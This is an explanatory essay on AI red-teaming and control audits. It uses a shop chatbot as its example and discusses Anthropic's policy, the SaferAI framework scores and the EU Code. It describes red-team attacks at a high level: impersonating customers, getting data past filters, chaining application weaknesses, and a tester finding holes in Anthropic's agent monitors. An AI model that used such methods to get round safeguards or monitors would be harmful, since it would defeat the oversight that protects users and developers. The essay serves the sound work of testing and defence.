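# Red-teaming to discover new AI risks and auditing known controls

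## What red-teaming and auditing mean

Red-teaming is testing in which people or artificial intelligence (AI) agents try to make a system or an organisation fail, either by acting as adversaries or by exploring freely. A control audit examines, against stated criteria, whether an organisation's safeguards are suitably designed and have operated as described. Organisations that develop or use AI commission both. An audit can establish that a known safeguard exists and has been running, while red-teaming can establish that the safeguard fails under attack or that there is a danger nobody had thought to guard against. Computer security has long had a similar distinction. The testing guide that Souppaya and Scarfone (2008) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists finding vulnerabilities and verifying compliance with a policy as different uses of a security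 test.

A control is any measure meant to reduce a risk. For example, an online shop might have a customer-service chatbot that can look up orders. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learned to write replies from huge amounts of text. One control is a filter that reads each draft reply and blocks any that contains personal data about someone other than the customer in the conversation. Another is an access policy. Only six named employees may change the chatbot's instructions or read stored conversations, and a manager checks the list of names every three months. Other controls could include a rule that makes the model refuse certain requests, or a human review before a large refund goes out.

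### From war games to chat windows

The "red" in red-teaming comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a board game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red ones for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, which ran simulations for the US government, used red for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. After the intelligence failures around the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Iraq war, the US Army taught officers at a school in Fort Leavenworth another form of red-teaming, in which they challenged the assumptions in their own side's plans instead of playing the enemy.

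Computer security mostly adopted the practice of playing the enemy. The US National Security Agency set up red teams in the 1980s to assess classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for much the same work. NIST's glossary entry *red team* still describes an authorised group that emulates an adversary's attack "against an enterprise's security posture". The team may target an organisation's staff as well as its systems. The US government's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in ATO Pathways' *CA 8.2*, lists email, telephone calls and looking over people's shoulders among a red team's methods. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed red teams for AI in the same sense, as people who attack an organisation's systems and practices.

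The meaning of "red-teaming" loosened after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In August 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models in a competition at the hacker conference DEF CON, co-hosted by the White House. They tried, for instance, to get a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem, or to reveal a fake credit card number. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University observed that this kind of "red-teaming" might involve no hacking, since participants typed instructions into a finished model. According to CSET, this narrow usage leaves out model theft, training data poisoning and all AI systems that do not take text.

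In another respect, the official usage is very broad. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry describes "a structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help, and does not mention an adversary. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, goes further and applies the term to third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems in general. A customer who reads that a red team tested a shop's chatbot therefore cannot tell whether skilled intruders spent months on the company's network or volunteers spent an hour at a chat window.

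### Four ways to test one chatbot

We can compare four common activities by what the tester starts with and what the client has at the end. For the shop, they would look like this.

| Activity | What goes in | What the tester does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark evaluation | A fixed set of customer questions and a rule for marking replies | Runs every question and marks every reply | A score that the shop can compare across models |
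| Penetration test | A named target, such as the chatbot and its order database, with limits on time and method | Looks for weaknesses and combines them to gain more access | A list of exploitable weaknesses, with demonstrations |
| Red-teaming | A goal or an open brief, an assumed attacker and agreed rules | Plays the attacker or explores, and changes course as the system responds | Accounts of how the system failed and of attempts that did not work |
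| Control audit | The written access policy, criteria for judging it and records from a stated period | Reads the policy, interviews staff and checks records | A finding on each criterion, with any exceptions |

Penetration testing and red-teaming are the most alike. In one definition from NIST's *penetration testing* entry, assessors try to defeat a system's security features under specific constraints. These include time, resources and skills, according to the control text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*. A red-team exercise is broader, covering the full spectrum of an organisation's policies, processes and defences, according to the Center for Internet Security (CIS). A penetration tester at the shop might look for a way into the order database through the chatbot. A red team with the goal "obtain a customer's home address" might do that, or phone the help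 desk and pose as a new employee.

A benchmark's questions, unlike a red-teamer's, stay the same whatever the system replies. This makes scores comparable but prevents testers from following up a suspicious answer. In practice the two methods overlap, because red-teamers save their prompts in datasets that other people reuse. Rerunning a fixed set of attacks measures resistance to those attacks but does little to find new ones. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets, and found that a practitioner's disciplinary background shaped whether they framed red-teaming as exploration or as classification.

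The usual measure from such a run is the attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the harmful result. If 30 of 500 attempts get another customer's data past a shop's filter, the rate is 6%. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) cautions that the rate describes one session and may differ in the next. It adds that the rate depends on whether the prompts suit the application, so comparing a shop's chatbot with a bank's by this rate alone can mislead. A thief who can keep trying needs only one success, and a rate measured on someone else's attempts is a poor guide to how long that would take.

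An audit doesn't have to involve an attack. For example, CIS publishes a check on whether a company holds regular red-team exercises. The assessor reads the company's testing policy, notes how often it schedules an exercise, asks security staff when the last one took place, and records a one if the policy contains the schedule and a zero if it doesn't. A company could pass with exercises too weak to find anything. At the shop, an auditor would compare the six names in the access policy with the existing accounts and look for evidence of the manager's quarterly checks. A missing check would be a finding that prompting the chatbot could not reveal.

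Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, repeat an earlier warning from Wood and Duggan that red-teaming "is not an audit", because people who mistake it for one may share less about the weaknesses they know of. An engineer who expects a grade, for example, has a reason not to mention the part of the filter that worries her.

An independent tester can do either red-teaming or auditing, where independent means outside the developer and with findings the developer cannot dictate or suppress. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, similarly distinguishes two kinds of third-party assessment. In a confirmatory assessment, which is close to auditing, the third party examines how the developer did its own assessments and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. In a robustness assessment, the third party uses its own methods to test the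 developer's safety claims.

### Known risks and unlisted ones

Large AI developers now publish safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and managing severe risks from their models. These start from risk domains, broad categories of harm such as biological weapons or cyberattack. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these policies and found that most developers monitor between two and four domains. Its criteria follow *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts established practice from other safety-critical industries. Suppose the shop's list has two less severe domains, fraud and loss of personal data.

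A domain is too broad to test by itself, so a risk model breaks it down into a step-by-step account of how the system could lead to a particular harm. In a fraud at the shop, a thief might learn a customer's name and recent purchase from social media, persuade the chatbot that he is that customer, get the delivery details from it, and collect the parcel. Each step is a place for a control that can be tested. Stelling and colleagues note that Meta's framework has larger scenarios of this kind, including one in which AI automates every step of compromising a well-protected corporate network.

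Now suppose the shop lets the chatbot change delivery addresses. Fraud was already on the list, but a thief no longer has to be near the customer's home. This is a changed risk profile, meaning a new route to harm or a new level of danger within a risk domain already on the list. A new level of danger would arise if the shop's parent company connected the same chatbot to the orders of twenty other shops. The list of domains would stay the same, so a reviewer who checked only the list would miss the change.

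One kind of red-teaming, a control attack test, checks whether a known control, here the filter, holds against someone trying to defeat it. Another kind, open-ended red-teaming, looks for risks that the developer has not yet listed. For example, testers might discover that the chatbot invents refund promises that customers then rely on. This harm falls under neither fraud nor data loss, and it could occur even if the filter worked perfectly.

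### The model, the product and the company

"We red-teamed the chatbot" can refer to tests of very different targets. A test of the model sends prompts to the language model alone, perhaps before the shop has bought it. A test of the product also covers the filter, the customer login and the order database. A test of the company's security programme examines the arrangements around the product: who holds accounts, whether anyone reads the logs, how the help desk checks a caller's identity, and how fast staff react to an alarm.

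Good results on one target do not carry over to another. The model may refuse every request for an address while a former employee's account still opens the stored conversations. Conversely, an easily tricked model does less damage if the database releases only the logged-in customer's records. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that individually safe components can combine into a vulnerable system, and that designers can build a secure system from insecure components if they put proper controls around them. It adds that real attackers take the easiest way in, whether or not it runs through the AI.

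Majumdar and colleagues want red-teaming to cover a system's whole life, from the first idea to retirement, as well as tests of the model. Their red team would begin by asking whether the organization needs AI for the job at all. This is closer to the military red-teaming taught at Fort Leavenworth than to the model testing at DEF CON, and a tester with access only to a chat window could not do it.

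### The 2024 survey and what followed

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded, mentioned red-teaming eight times. Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to find out what the practice consisted of by gathering six public cases (Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two early versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the DEF CON event) and surveying 104 research papers.

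The cases had little in common. One looked for risks to national security, while others asked testers for "harmful" behaviour in general. Some developers ran a single round, and some used early rounds to decide where to dig. The testers were hand-picked experts, crowdworkers or other language models. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two developers described six or seven months of testing before release. These settings affected the findings: some testers with little time kept going back to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. (The wording of their instructions matters as well.)

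Follow-up varied just as much. In every case, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but no developer decided against releasing its model. Only half of the cases included public examples of what went wrong, though one developer released all 38,961 of its recorded attacks. None included a complete cost. Outsiders often could not tell whether the fixes had worked.

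The 104 research papers also varied in the harms they covered and the methods they used. Sixty-nine dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that the survey treats as unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private data. People did the testing by hand in 20 papers and with help from AI in 42. The rest used automated search or attacks on a particular part of a system.

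Feffer and colleagues thought red-teaming was valuable, but they judged that its use as a catch-all answer to regulators "verges on security theater", a display of protection that reassures people without making them much safer. A developer could announce that it had red-teamed a model without saying what the testers found or what it fixed. This criticism is convincing about the public record but weaker about what happened inside the companies, because the survey relies on what they chose to disclose, and its six cases, found through news stories and reports, are not a representative sample.

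In later work, methods have changed more than definitions. Srivastava and colleagues describe a shift from handwritten prompts to automated, large-scale testing, and from single replies to AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. But CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, on a second DEF CON exercise, points out that no automated tool can decide which failures a tester should look for, and the judges there still spent the weekend evaluating reports by hand. Participants in a December 2024 workshop generally agreed that AI red-teaming involves adversarial methods, according to CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), though some practitioners dispute even that. The workshop also found no established best practices.

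AI red-teaming also remained distant from computer security. Sinha and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2024 survey, draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about security red teams. None of the AI papers reported a planning stage in which tester and client agree on goals and rules, or a scan of the surrounding software for weaknesses. None of the security papers reported an attack on an AI component. A business that wants its chatbot tested the way a real attacker would approach it may have to hire from both groups.

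## Deciding which question the test must answer

Suppose the shop's manager has money for ten days of outside testing and writes a one-line brief, "check that the chatbot is safe". One tester might compare the accounts on the system with the six names in the access policy. Another might try to get a stranger's address past the filter. A third, who knew the shop's history, might ask what changed when the chatbot became able to edit delivery addresses. A fourth might talk to it about anything and see what goes wrong. All four would have followed the brief, but from one tester's clean report the manager would learn almost nothing about the problems the others were looking for.

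The manager can avoid this by choosing among four questions before hiring anyone:

- Does a control exist, and has it operated as described?
- Does it withstand someone who is trying to defeat it?
- Has the risk profile changed inside a domain that is already on the list?
- Is there a risk domain that nobody has listed?

One contract can cover several of these questions, but each needs its own plan and conclusion, because the same result means different things depending on the question.

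### What a failure proves and what a clean result proves

| Question | What one confirmed failure proves | What finding no failure proves |
|---|---|---|
| Does a control exist and operate? | The control was missing or lapsed on that occasion, whether or not anyone took advantage | The control existed and ran in the records examined, though it may be easy to defeat |
| Does it withstand an attacker? | Someone with the testers' access and skill can defeat it | These testers did not defeat it with these methods in this time |
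| Has the risk profile changed inside a listed domain? | There is a new route to the harm, or a worse version of it, and the old risk model is out of date | The changes that the testers thought to examine made no difference they could detect |
| Is there an unlisted domain? | The list is incomplete | Very little: nothing new turned up where the testers happened to look |

A failure counts only once someone has confirmed it. If the chatbot produces a home address, the tester has to check that the address belongs to a real customer, since a language model may have made it up. After that, one case is enough. "This filter can leak an address" needs a single example, and a thousand later successes by the filter won't make it false. "This filter never leaks an address" is a claim about every message anyone could ever send. (One example still doesn't show how often the leak happens or how much harm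 it would do.)

How much a clean result should reassure the manager depends on how likely the test was to catch the problem if it existed. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the filter has a serious hole. If the test would catch such a hole nine times in ten, a clean result lowers that probability to about 9%. If the test would catch it only one time in ten, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 47%, so she has learned very little. In general, if *p* is the probability of a hole before the test and *d* is the chance that the test would detect it, the probability after a clean result is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

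The four questions differ mainly in *d*. An auditor looking for four quarterly checks knows what a missing one looks like and can look for all four, so *d* is close to one. With thousands of records, the auditor draws a sample, and *d* depends on the sample's size. A red team attacking the filter can recognise success but can't try every message. Testers looking for a changed risk profile at least have a known harm to reason back from. Someone searching for an unlisted domain doesn't know what it would look like, so any figure for *d* would be close to a guess.

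A developer's own records show how *d* can slip without anyone noticing. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and reported where it had fallen short. It had finished one round of model evaluations three days late, and some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The delay is easy to find by checking dates. The missing techniques matter more, because without them a model may seem unable to do something dangerous that it can do. Anthropic judged the risk that it had badly underestimated its models to be low, but checking deadlines could not have shown whether that judgment was right.

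One remedy is to reverse the burden of proof. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to make a positive case that a new model was unlikely to reach certain dangerous capabilities, or else act as though the model had them. It also required testers to work with versions of the model that lacked safety training, on the assumption that attackers might get around that training or steal the model. These rules make it less likely that a weak test will be mistaken for evidence of safety.

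### One audit clause, several questions

The same policy has a short clause on audits that is a good exercise in telling the questions apart. The clause is part of a security standard for models with certain dangerous capabilities. The standard is meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

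Under the clause, Anthropic would develop plans to audit the design and implementation of its security programme and share the findings with management. It expected the audits to include independent validation of its threat modelling and risk assessment, sample-based checks of whether the defined controls operate effectively, and periodic, broadly scoped, independent testing by well-known expert red-teamers.

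Validating a threat model means checking the company's account of who might steal the weights and how. Anthropic's account included criminal groups, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that process the weights. It excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, and insiders who have that access or can request it. A validator might object that one of the excluded groups has become a realistic threat. If the validator is right, the risk profile within a known domain has changed, and some controls may be aimed at the wrong people.

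A sample-based audit tests whether controls exist and operate. In 2024, Anthropic described plans to require more than one person to authorise access to model weights. An auditor could sample approvals and check whether more than one person authorised each. That would show whether staff followed the rule, but not whether an intruder could reach the weights without requesting approval.

The red-teamers would try to find that out. Their remit is broad, so they may also happen to find a route to the weights that the threat model lacks, which could help answer the changed-profile question. But "broadly scoped" here means broad across the security programme. A team could spend months on the company's networks, buildings and staff without sending the model a prompt. If the model had a harmful tendency that nobody had thought of, none of the three activities would be aimed at finding it.

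The commitment is also weaker than it may seem, because Anthropic promised to develop plans for audits and said only what it *expected* them to include. Someone judging compliance could ask to see the plans but would need other evidence that the audits took place.

Other parts of version 2.2 deal with the model itself. Before releasing a model with certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had to show through red-teaming that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help from it. Meeting this requirement means using a control attack test to support a clean result, the kind of conclusion such tests support least well. Anthropic left the hours, the level of access and the pass mark open, partly because the right threshold depends on how well it can monitor use and respond to a successful attack. That reason is reasonable, but leaving these terms open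 means that two red-teaming exercises of very different strength could both meet the requirement.

The policy also specified when Anthropic would check whether a known danger had grown. It would reassess a model comprehensively if the model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. Anthropic then had to argue that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threats for each capability threshold, and that no threat it wasn't evaluating posed a substantial risk. This came close to a duty to look for unlisted threats, but it applied only to the thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, and Anthropic could meet it with a good argument, without using any particular search method.

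### Why one policy scored 75% and 0%

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, scored this version of the policy in a study first published in December 2025 and revised in 2026. They applied 65 weighted criteria to each of the twelve frameworks. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the practice, 10% means it only acknowledges it, and 100% means its commitment is exemplary. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

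Anthropic received 75% for involving external auditors and 0% for identifying unknown risks. The study attributes the 75% to Anthropic's commitment to commission a third party, about once a year, to review whether it had followed its own policy. The company limited this review to procedure and excluded "substantive outcomes". The security audit clause contributed instead to two scores of 25%, one for internal audit and one for outside vetting of how the company monitors its safeguards.

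The yearly review therefore checks whether the policy's own procedures, which serve as the controls, exist and operate. A reviewer could confirm that the right executives had received and approved a report on a model's dangers, but would have no duty to ask whether the report had missed any.

For the unknown-risk criterion, Stelling and colleagues looked for a commitment to a pre-release process *dedicated* to identifying unknown risks from the model. The process could look for new risk domains, or for new risk models and changed risk profiles within domains already listed. Their example of a changed profile is a model that becomes better at tasks it has had no examples of because it can take in much longer inputs. They also wanted details of the team's time, resources, access and expertise, with reasons for thinking these adequate. An internal process carried 70% of the weight and an external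 one 30%. Testing the security programme doesn't count under this definition, however good the testers are.

The definition merges two of the four questions, since a search for changed profiles and a search for new domains would both earn credit. This barely affects the results, because nine of the twelve companies got 0%. Amazon got 10% for saying that its internal and external red-teamers help uncover emerging capabilities, although it committed to no process for finding new risks. G42 and NVIDIA each got 7%. On most criteria a weak developer could copy a stronger one, and a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 10% on unknown risks.

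The frameworks had even less on what happens after a red team finds a new danger. Someone then has to work out which risk models it affects and whether the existing controls still make sense. Eleven companies scored 0% on feeding red-team findings into risk models, and NVIDIA scored 10%. Meta did better on risks that appear after release, scoring 75% for having a way to bring them into its assessments. But its process starts only when a model could enable a threat scenario from end to end, and Stelling and colleagues point out that this could miss harmful capabilities at lower levels.

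In an early version of its framework, OpenAI described a dedicated workstream for adding new categories of risk as they emerged, and conceded that the existing categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive". OpenAI later dropped this emphasis on "unknown unknowns", and Stelling and colleagues say the framework would have scored higher if OpenAI had kept it. Even so, OpenAI had the best overall score for risk identification, 32%, mostly because it classified known risks well. A client who reads only that score could wrongly conclude that OpenAI also searches well for new risks.

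These numbers measure written commitments, and a company's practice can be better or worse. Anthropic's researchers described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, for instance, but the company received no credit for it in the study because the work might have been a one-off experiment. A score of 0% is therefore no evidence that nobody at a company is looking for new risks. Conversely, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to share evaluation results. Companies also have a reason to commit to less in writing than they do in practice, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation of its own framework.

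The study gives companies credit for making a commitment and doesn't assess whether the process behind it is any good. Scoring also took judgement, which the researchers tried to control by reviewing each other's scores and publishing their reasons. They had some stake in the subject, since SaferAI helped write G42's framework and Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, led the earlier work that the criteria come from. These points are a reason to ignore the gap between a 0% and a 7%, but they do little to explain why all twelve companies scored 10% or less on the same criterion.

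### What Anthropic's policy requires now

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It no longer includes the security audit clause, with its validators, samplers and red-teamers.

In its place, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must set out its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, how each could come about, the evidence from testing, and the safeguards in place and how well they work. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. An outsider who thinks the company has left out a danger can see and dispute the criteria that led to the omission, which a list of domains alone would not allow. However, stating these criteria is not the same as searching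 for unlisted domains, and the policy contains no dedicated process for doing that.

The yearly third-party review still covers only procedure. In a second kind of outside review, reviewers judge whether a Risk Report contains enough information and sound reasoning, and say whether they disagree with its main claims. These reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish anything except confidential information. The promise to let them publish is valuable because all twelve frameworks in the SaferAI study scored 0% on letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

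This review is compulsory only when two conditions both hold. The report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, for example because it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, and the public version is so heavily redacted that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the company's board, can request a review at other times. Either way, the reviewers' basic task is to assess a document, and the policy doesn't require them to test the model.

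Anthropic's most concrete recent commitment on red-teaming was to test a known control, its chemical and biological weapons filters. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record a goal of finding ways past these filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. The company declared the goal complete in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of several months of bounties on its biological weapons filters. This is progress in testing whether a filter withstands attack, but it doesn't show whether the company has filters for the right things.

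One of the central claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the models it covers. Misalignment here means that a model has aims or tendencies its developer didn't intend. The claim is based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and an assessment of the current models. Anthropic argues separately that its threat modelling is sufficient. Misalignment was already on the company's list of risks, and "unknown" refers to forms of it that testing may have missed in a particular model. The claim is therefore a clean result within a listed domain. Using several kinds of evidence to support it is sensible, since each might catch what another would miss, but none of them would reveal a domain that is missing from the list.

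### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm). According to Stelling and colleagues, developers can show that they comply by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

The Code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, treats identifying risks and testing for them as separate duties. To identify risks, signatories must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. They must also compile a longer list of risks that could stem from the model, starting from broad categories such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and drawing on information about similar models, serious incidents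 and near misses. This is a real attempt to get beyond a fixed list, but it mainly involves gathering and analysing information, and signatories could do it without exploring the model.

Open-ended testing comes at the later stage, when signatories analyse a risk they have already identified. Their evaluations must include some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour, the limits of the model's capabilities, or emergent properties. The stated purpose is to understand the identified risk better, so a developer could comply by exploring freely within a domain such as cyberattack, which would address whether the risk profile has changed. Testers might well come across a new domain this way, and a good developer would want to hear about it, but the Code requires open-ended testing only in domains already identified. Even so, it requires more than any of the twelve frameworks in the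 SaferAI study promised.

### Listed threats first, or open search?

Nobody has the resources to pursue all four questions fully. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it found that evaluating models every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequency over thoroughness and better methods, and it lengthened the interval to six months. The shop will certainly have to make similar trade-offs, since even one of the best-funded developers does.

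One argument for starting with listed threats is that somebody had reasons for listing them. Anthropic chose its priorities using commissioned research, subject experts, forecasters and talks with other companies. If a harm would be irreversible and there is already a plausible account of how it would happen, it would be hard to justify leaving the control untested to look for something more surprising. Tests of listed threats are also easier to act on, because the client knows what failure looks like and there is usually a control to repair and someone responsible for it.

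The requirement that risks be measurable strengthens this case. OpenAI and Meta each publish criteria for deciding which risks to include. Stelling and colleagues summarize them as broadly requiring a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Cohere left out some risks, saying that research on them was still immature. Such criteria make a list slow to grow, though it is fair to ask what a company should do about a danger that no one can yet measure. A new danger is hard to measure because nobody has studied it, and if it stays off the list for that reason, nobody may be assigned to study it.

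The argument for open search is that a test designed around fraud will only show whether fraud is present. Stelling and colleagues argue that new capabilities may bring risks unlike those anticipated, and that a developer without a process for finding them may learn of them only after they cause harm. Industries such as aviation improved by studying their accidents, but that method is poorly suited to irreversible or global harms. Anthropic accepted part of this argument in 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because they "may miss emerging risks".

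Attacking the same filter also has diminishing returns, since testers will probably learn more on the first day than on the fortieth. At some point, another day on the filter is worth less than a first day spent somewhere nobody has looked, even if that day is likely to turn up nothing. Where that point lies depends on how bad the unlisted harms might be and how good the testers are at recognising them, and neither is known in advance. Someone who thinks the current list covers nearly all the severe risks should spend almost all their effort on it. However, red-teaming turned up apparently overlooked harms in all six of Feffer and colleagues' cases, which gives reason to doubt that the list is so complete.

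On balance, listed threats should get most of the effort, and open search should get a fixed share that the client sets aside at the start. If open search gets only leftover time, it will usually get none, because there is always one more attack to try on the filter. The share should be larger for a new kind of product or after a big change in what a system can do, and smaller when a severe known weakness has not yet been fixed.

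With ten days, the shop might give six to attacking the filter and the customer login, one to the access records, one to the new address-change feature and two to open exploration. This split is a judgement the manager should be ready to defend. She should also agree with the testers beforehand on how they will word a clean result. They could write that the quarterly checks of the access records took place, but for the open exploration they could write at most that two people explored for two days in the areas they list and noticed nothing new.

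## Setting the scope of an adversarial test

Once the shop's manager knows which question she wants answered, she has to decide what the testers may touch, whom they should imitate and when they must stop. These decisions set the test's scope and limit what she can conclude from the result.

The chatbot can now change delivery addresses as well as answer questions, which makes it an AI agent, a model that takes actions through other software. It also gives her more to test than she can cover in ten days. According to the UK AI Security Institute, France's national institute for AI evaluation advises evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise to start with the decision the results will inform. If the manager must decide whether to leave address changes switched on over Christmas, most of the testing should focus on them.

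### Microsoft's template

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the five-part scheme that Microsoft's AI red team uses to plan and record its work. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products, including both bare models and complete applications.

| Part | What it records | Example from the shop |
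|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | The chatbot with its filter, customer login and order database |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A thief who knows a customer's name and recent purchase |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the method at each stage and the steps for repeating it | Pose as the customer, then ask for a change of address |
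| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | The chatbot accepts a recent purchase as proof of identity |
| Impact | The harm that follows | The parcel goes to the thief |

The actor can also be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident, and Microsoft's testers imitate these users too. At the shop, a customer with two accounts might accidentally confuse the chatbot into sending a parcel to her old flat, and the shop would lose the parcel.

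Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the impact, which comes last in the scheme, and working back to the ways someone could bring it about. A team that starts from a favourite attack technique may prove that the technique works without showing why that matters. To identify impacts, Bullwinkel and colleagues ask what the system can do and where people will use it. Limited capabilities can rule out some tests, because a small model that can't understand a complicated input isn't vulnerable to attacks that rely on such input. The setting can raise the stakes even for an unremarkable model, which is more dangerous when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write a story.

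One of the team's operations shows how the choice of impact shapes everything else. The testers wanted to know whether a leading model could help automate scams, so the actor was a scammer and the impact was a victim's loss of money or identity. They connected the model to readily available speech tools and built a system that could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. Had the scope covered only the model's written replies, they would have had no reason to build it. (Their demonstration proved that the parts fit together, which is different from knowing how many people would fall for the scam.)

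For a control attack test, the manager can fill in the system, the actor and the impact, and leave the testers to discover the rest. For open-ended red-teaming, she may be able to fill in only the system. In both cases she has to add the testers' time, access, skills and rules herself, because the scheme describes only vulnerabilities.

### Choosing the target and the attacker

Testers have made these choices very differently. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people and 190 on automation. They found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Four are how specific the domain is, how long the text is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. The other nine are what expertise the testers need, what they attack and through which interface,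 what they may do, what role they have, how someone judges the results, what format the output takes, how much time or how many attempts they get, whether they work simultaneously, and what they gain by taking part. Two exercises that supposedly test the same system for the same harm may differ on almost all of these dimensions.

Setting the scope starts with choosing the target, which can be the model alone or the finished product. Testing the model alone takes few resources and is easy to repeat, and any failure must come from the model. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attack on a bare model may not work on the finished product, while a team that ignores the filters and databases around the model will probably miss serious weaknesses. In one operation, Microsoft's testers extracted private user data by combining several weaknesses in an application, a route they could not have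 found by testing the model alone.

Testing the whole product is closer to what the manager's customers face, but a strong control can keep the testers from reaching a weak one. If they spend the whole week trying to get past the customer login, she learns nothing about the filter behind it. She can avoid this by agreeing in advance to give them a working account after a day or two, even if they haven't broken in.

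A test of the whole company is the most likely to find the easiest way in, but it is also the shallowest for a given budget, because the same ten days have to cover far more. A test of a narrow target with plenty of time goes deeper but is less likely to find the easiest way in. In early 2026, a staff member of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking a subset of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This is strong evidence about that subset, but it doesn't show what three weeks on the remaining systems would have found.

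The scope should define the assumed attacker with the same care. With a precise description, such as "a stranger with a customer account and no inside help", the manager knows which attackers a clean result covers. If the scope says "any attacker", the testers will tend to imitate people with their own skills and habits. Majumdar and colleagues report that most AI experts fail to consider insiders and that most testing is only in English. A shop with many Polish customers and high staff turnover should therefore include attacks in Polish and attacks by insiders in the scope. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state the context of use, since a test may represent a typical user, a specialist or someone malicious.

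It is tempting to assume the most sophisticated attacker available, on the theory that a system which withstands him will withstand everyone. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well as mathematically advanced ones, and sometimes better, and they recommend trying simple methods first because real attackers do. For a shop whose likely enemy is a parcel thief, this is good advice. It applies less well to a developer guarding a valuable model, whose attackers may have money and patience. (Regulators of banks have a formal version of this step, in which intelligence about real attackers determines the scenario.)

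### Harms, access, time and expertise

If the brief names a specific harm, the manager can compare this year's test with last year's, but testers have little reason to report anything else. An open brief is more likely to turn up unexpected problems, along with a lot of trivial misbehaviour that someone has to sort through. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that when a model gains a new ability, existing benchmarks measure only older ideas of harm, so Microsoft's red team explores unfamiliar scenarios and helps define new categories of harm.

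Realism and efficiency often conflict when deciding how much access to give testers. If testers have only a chat window, an ordinary customer could achieve anything they do. But a thief can spend months working out how the filter behaves, while the testers have days. Showing them the filter's rules partly makes up for the difference. An outsider may find it harder to reproduce a failure found that way, so testers should record the access each finding required. The manager also has to accept that she is giving strangers a description of her defences.

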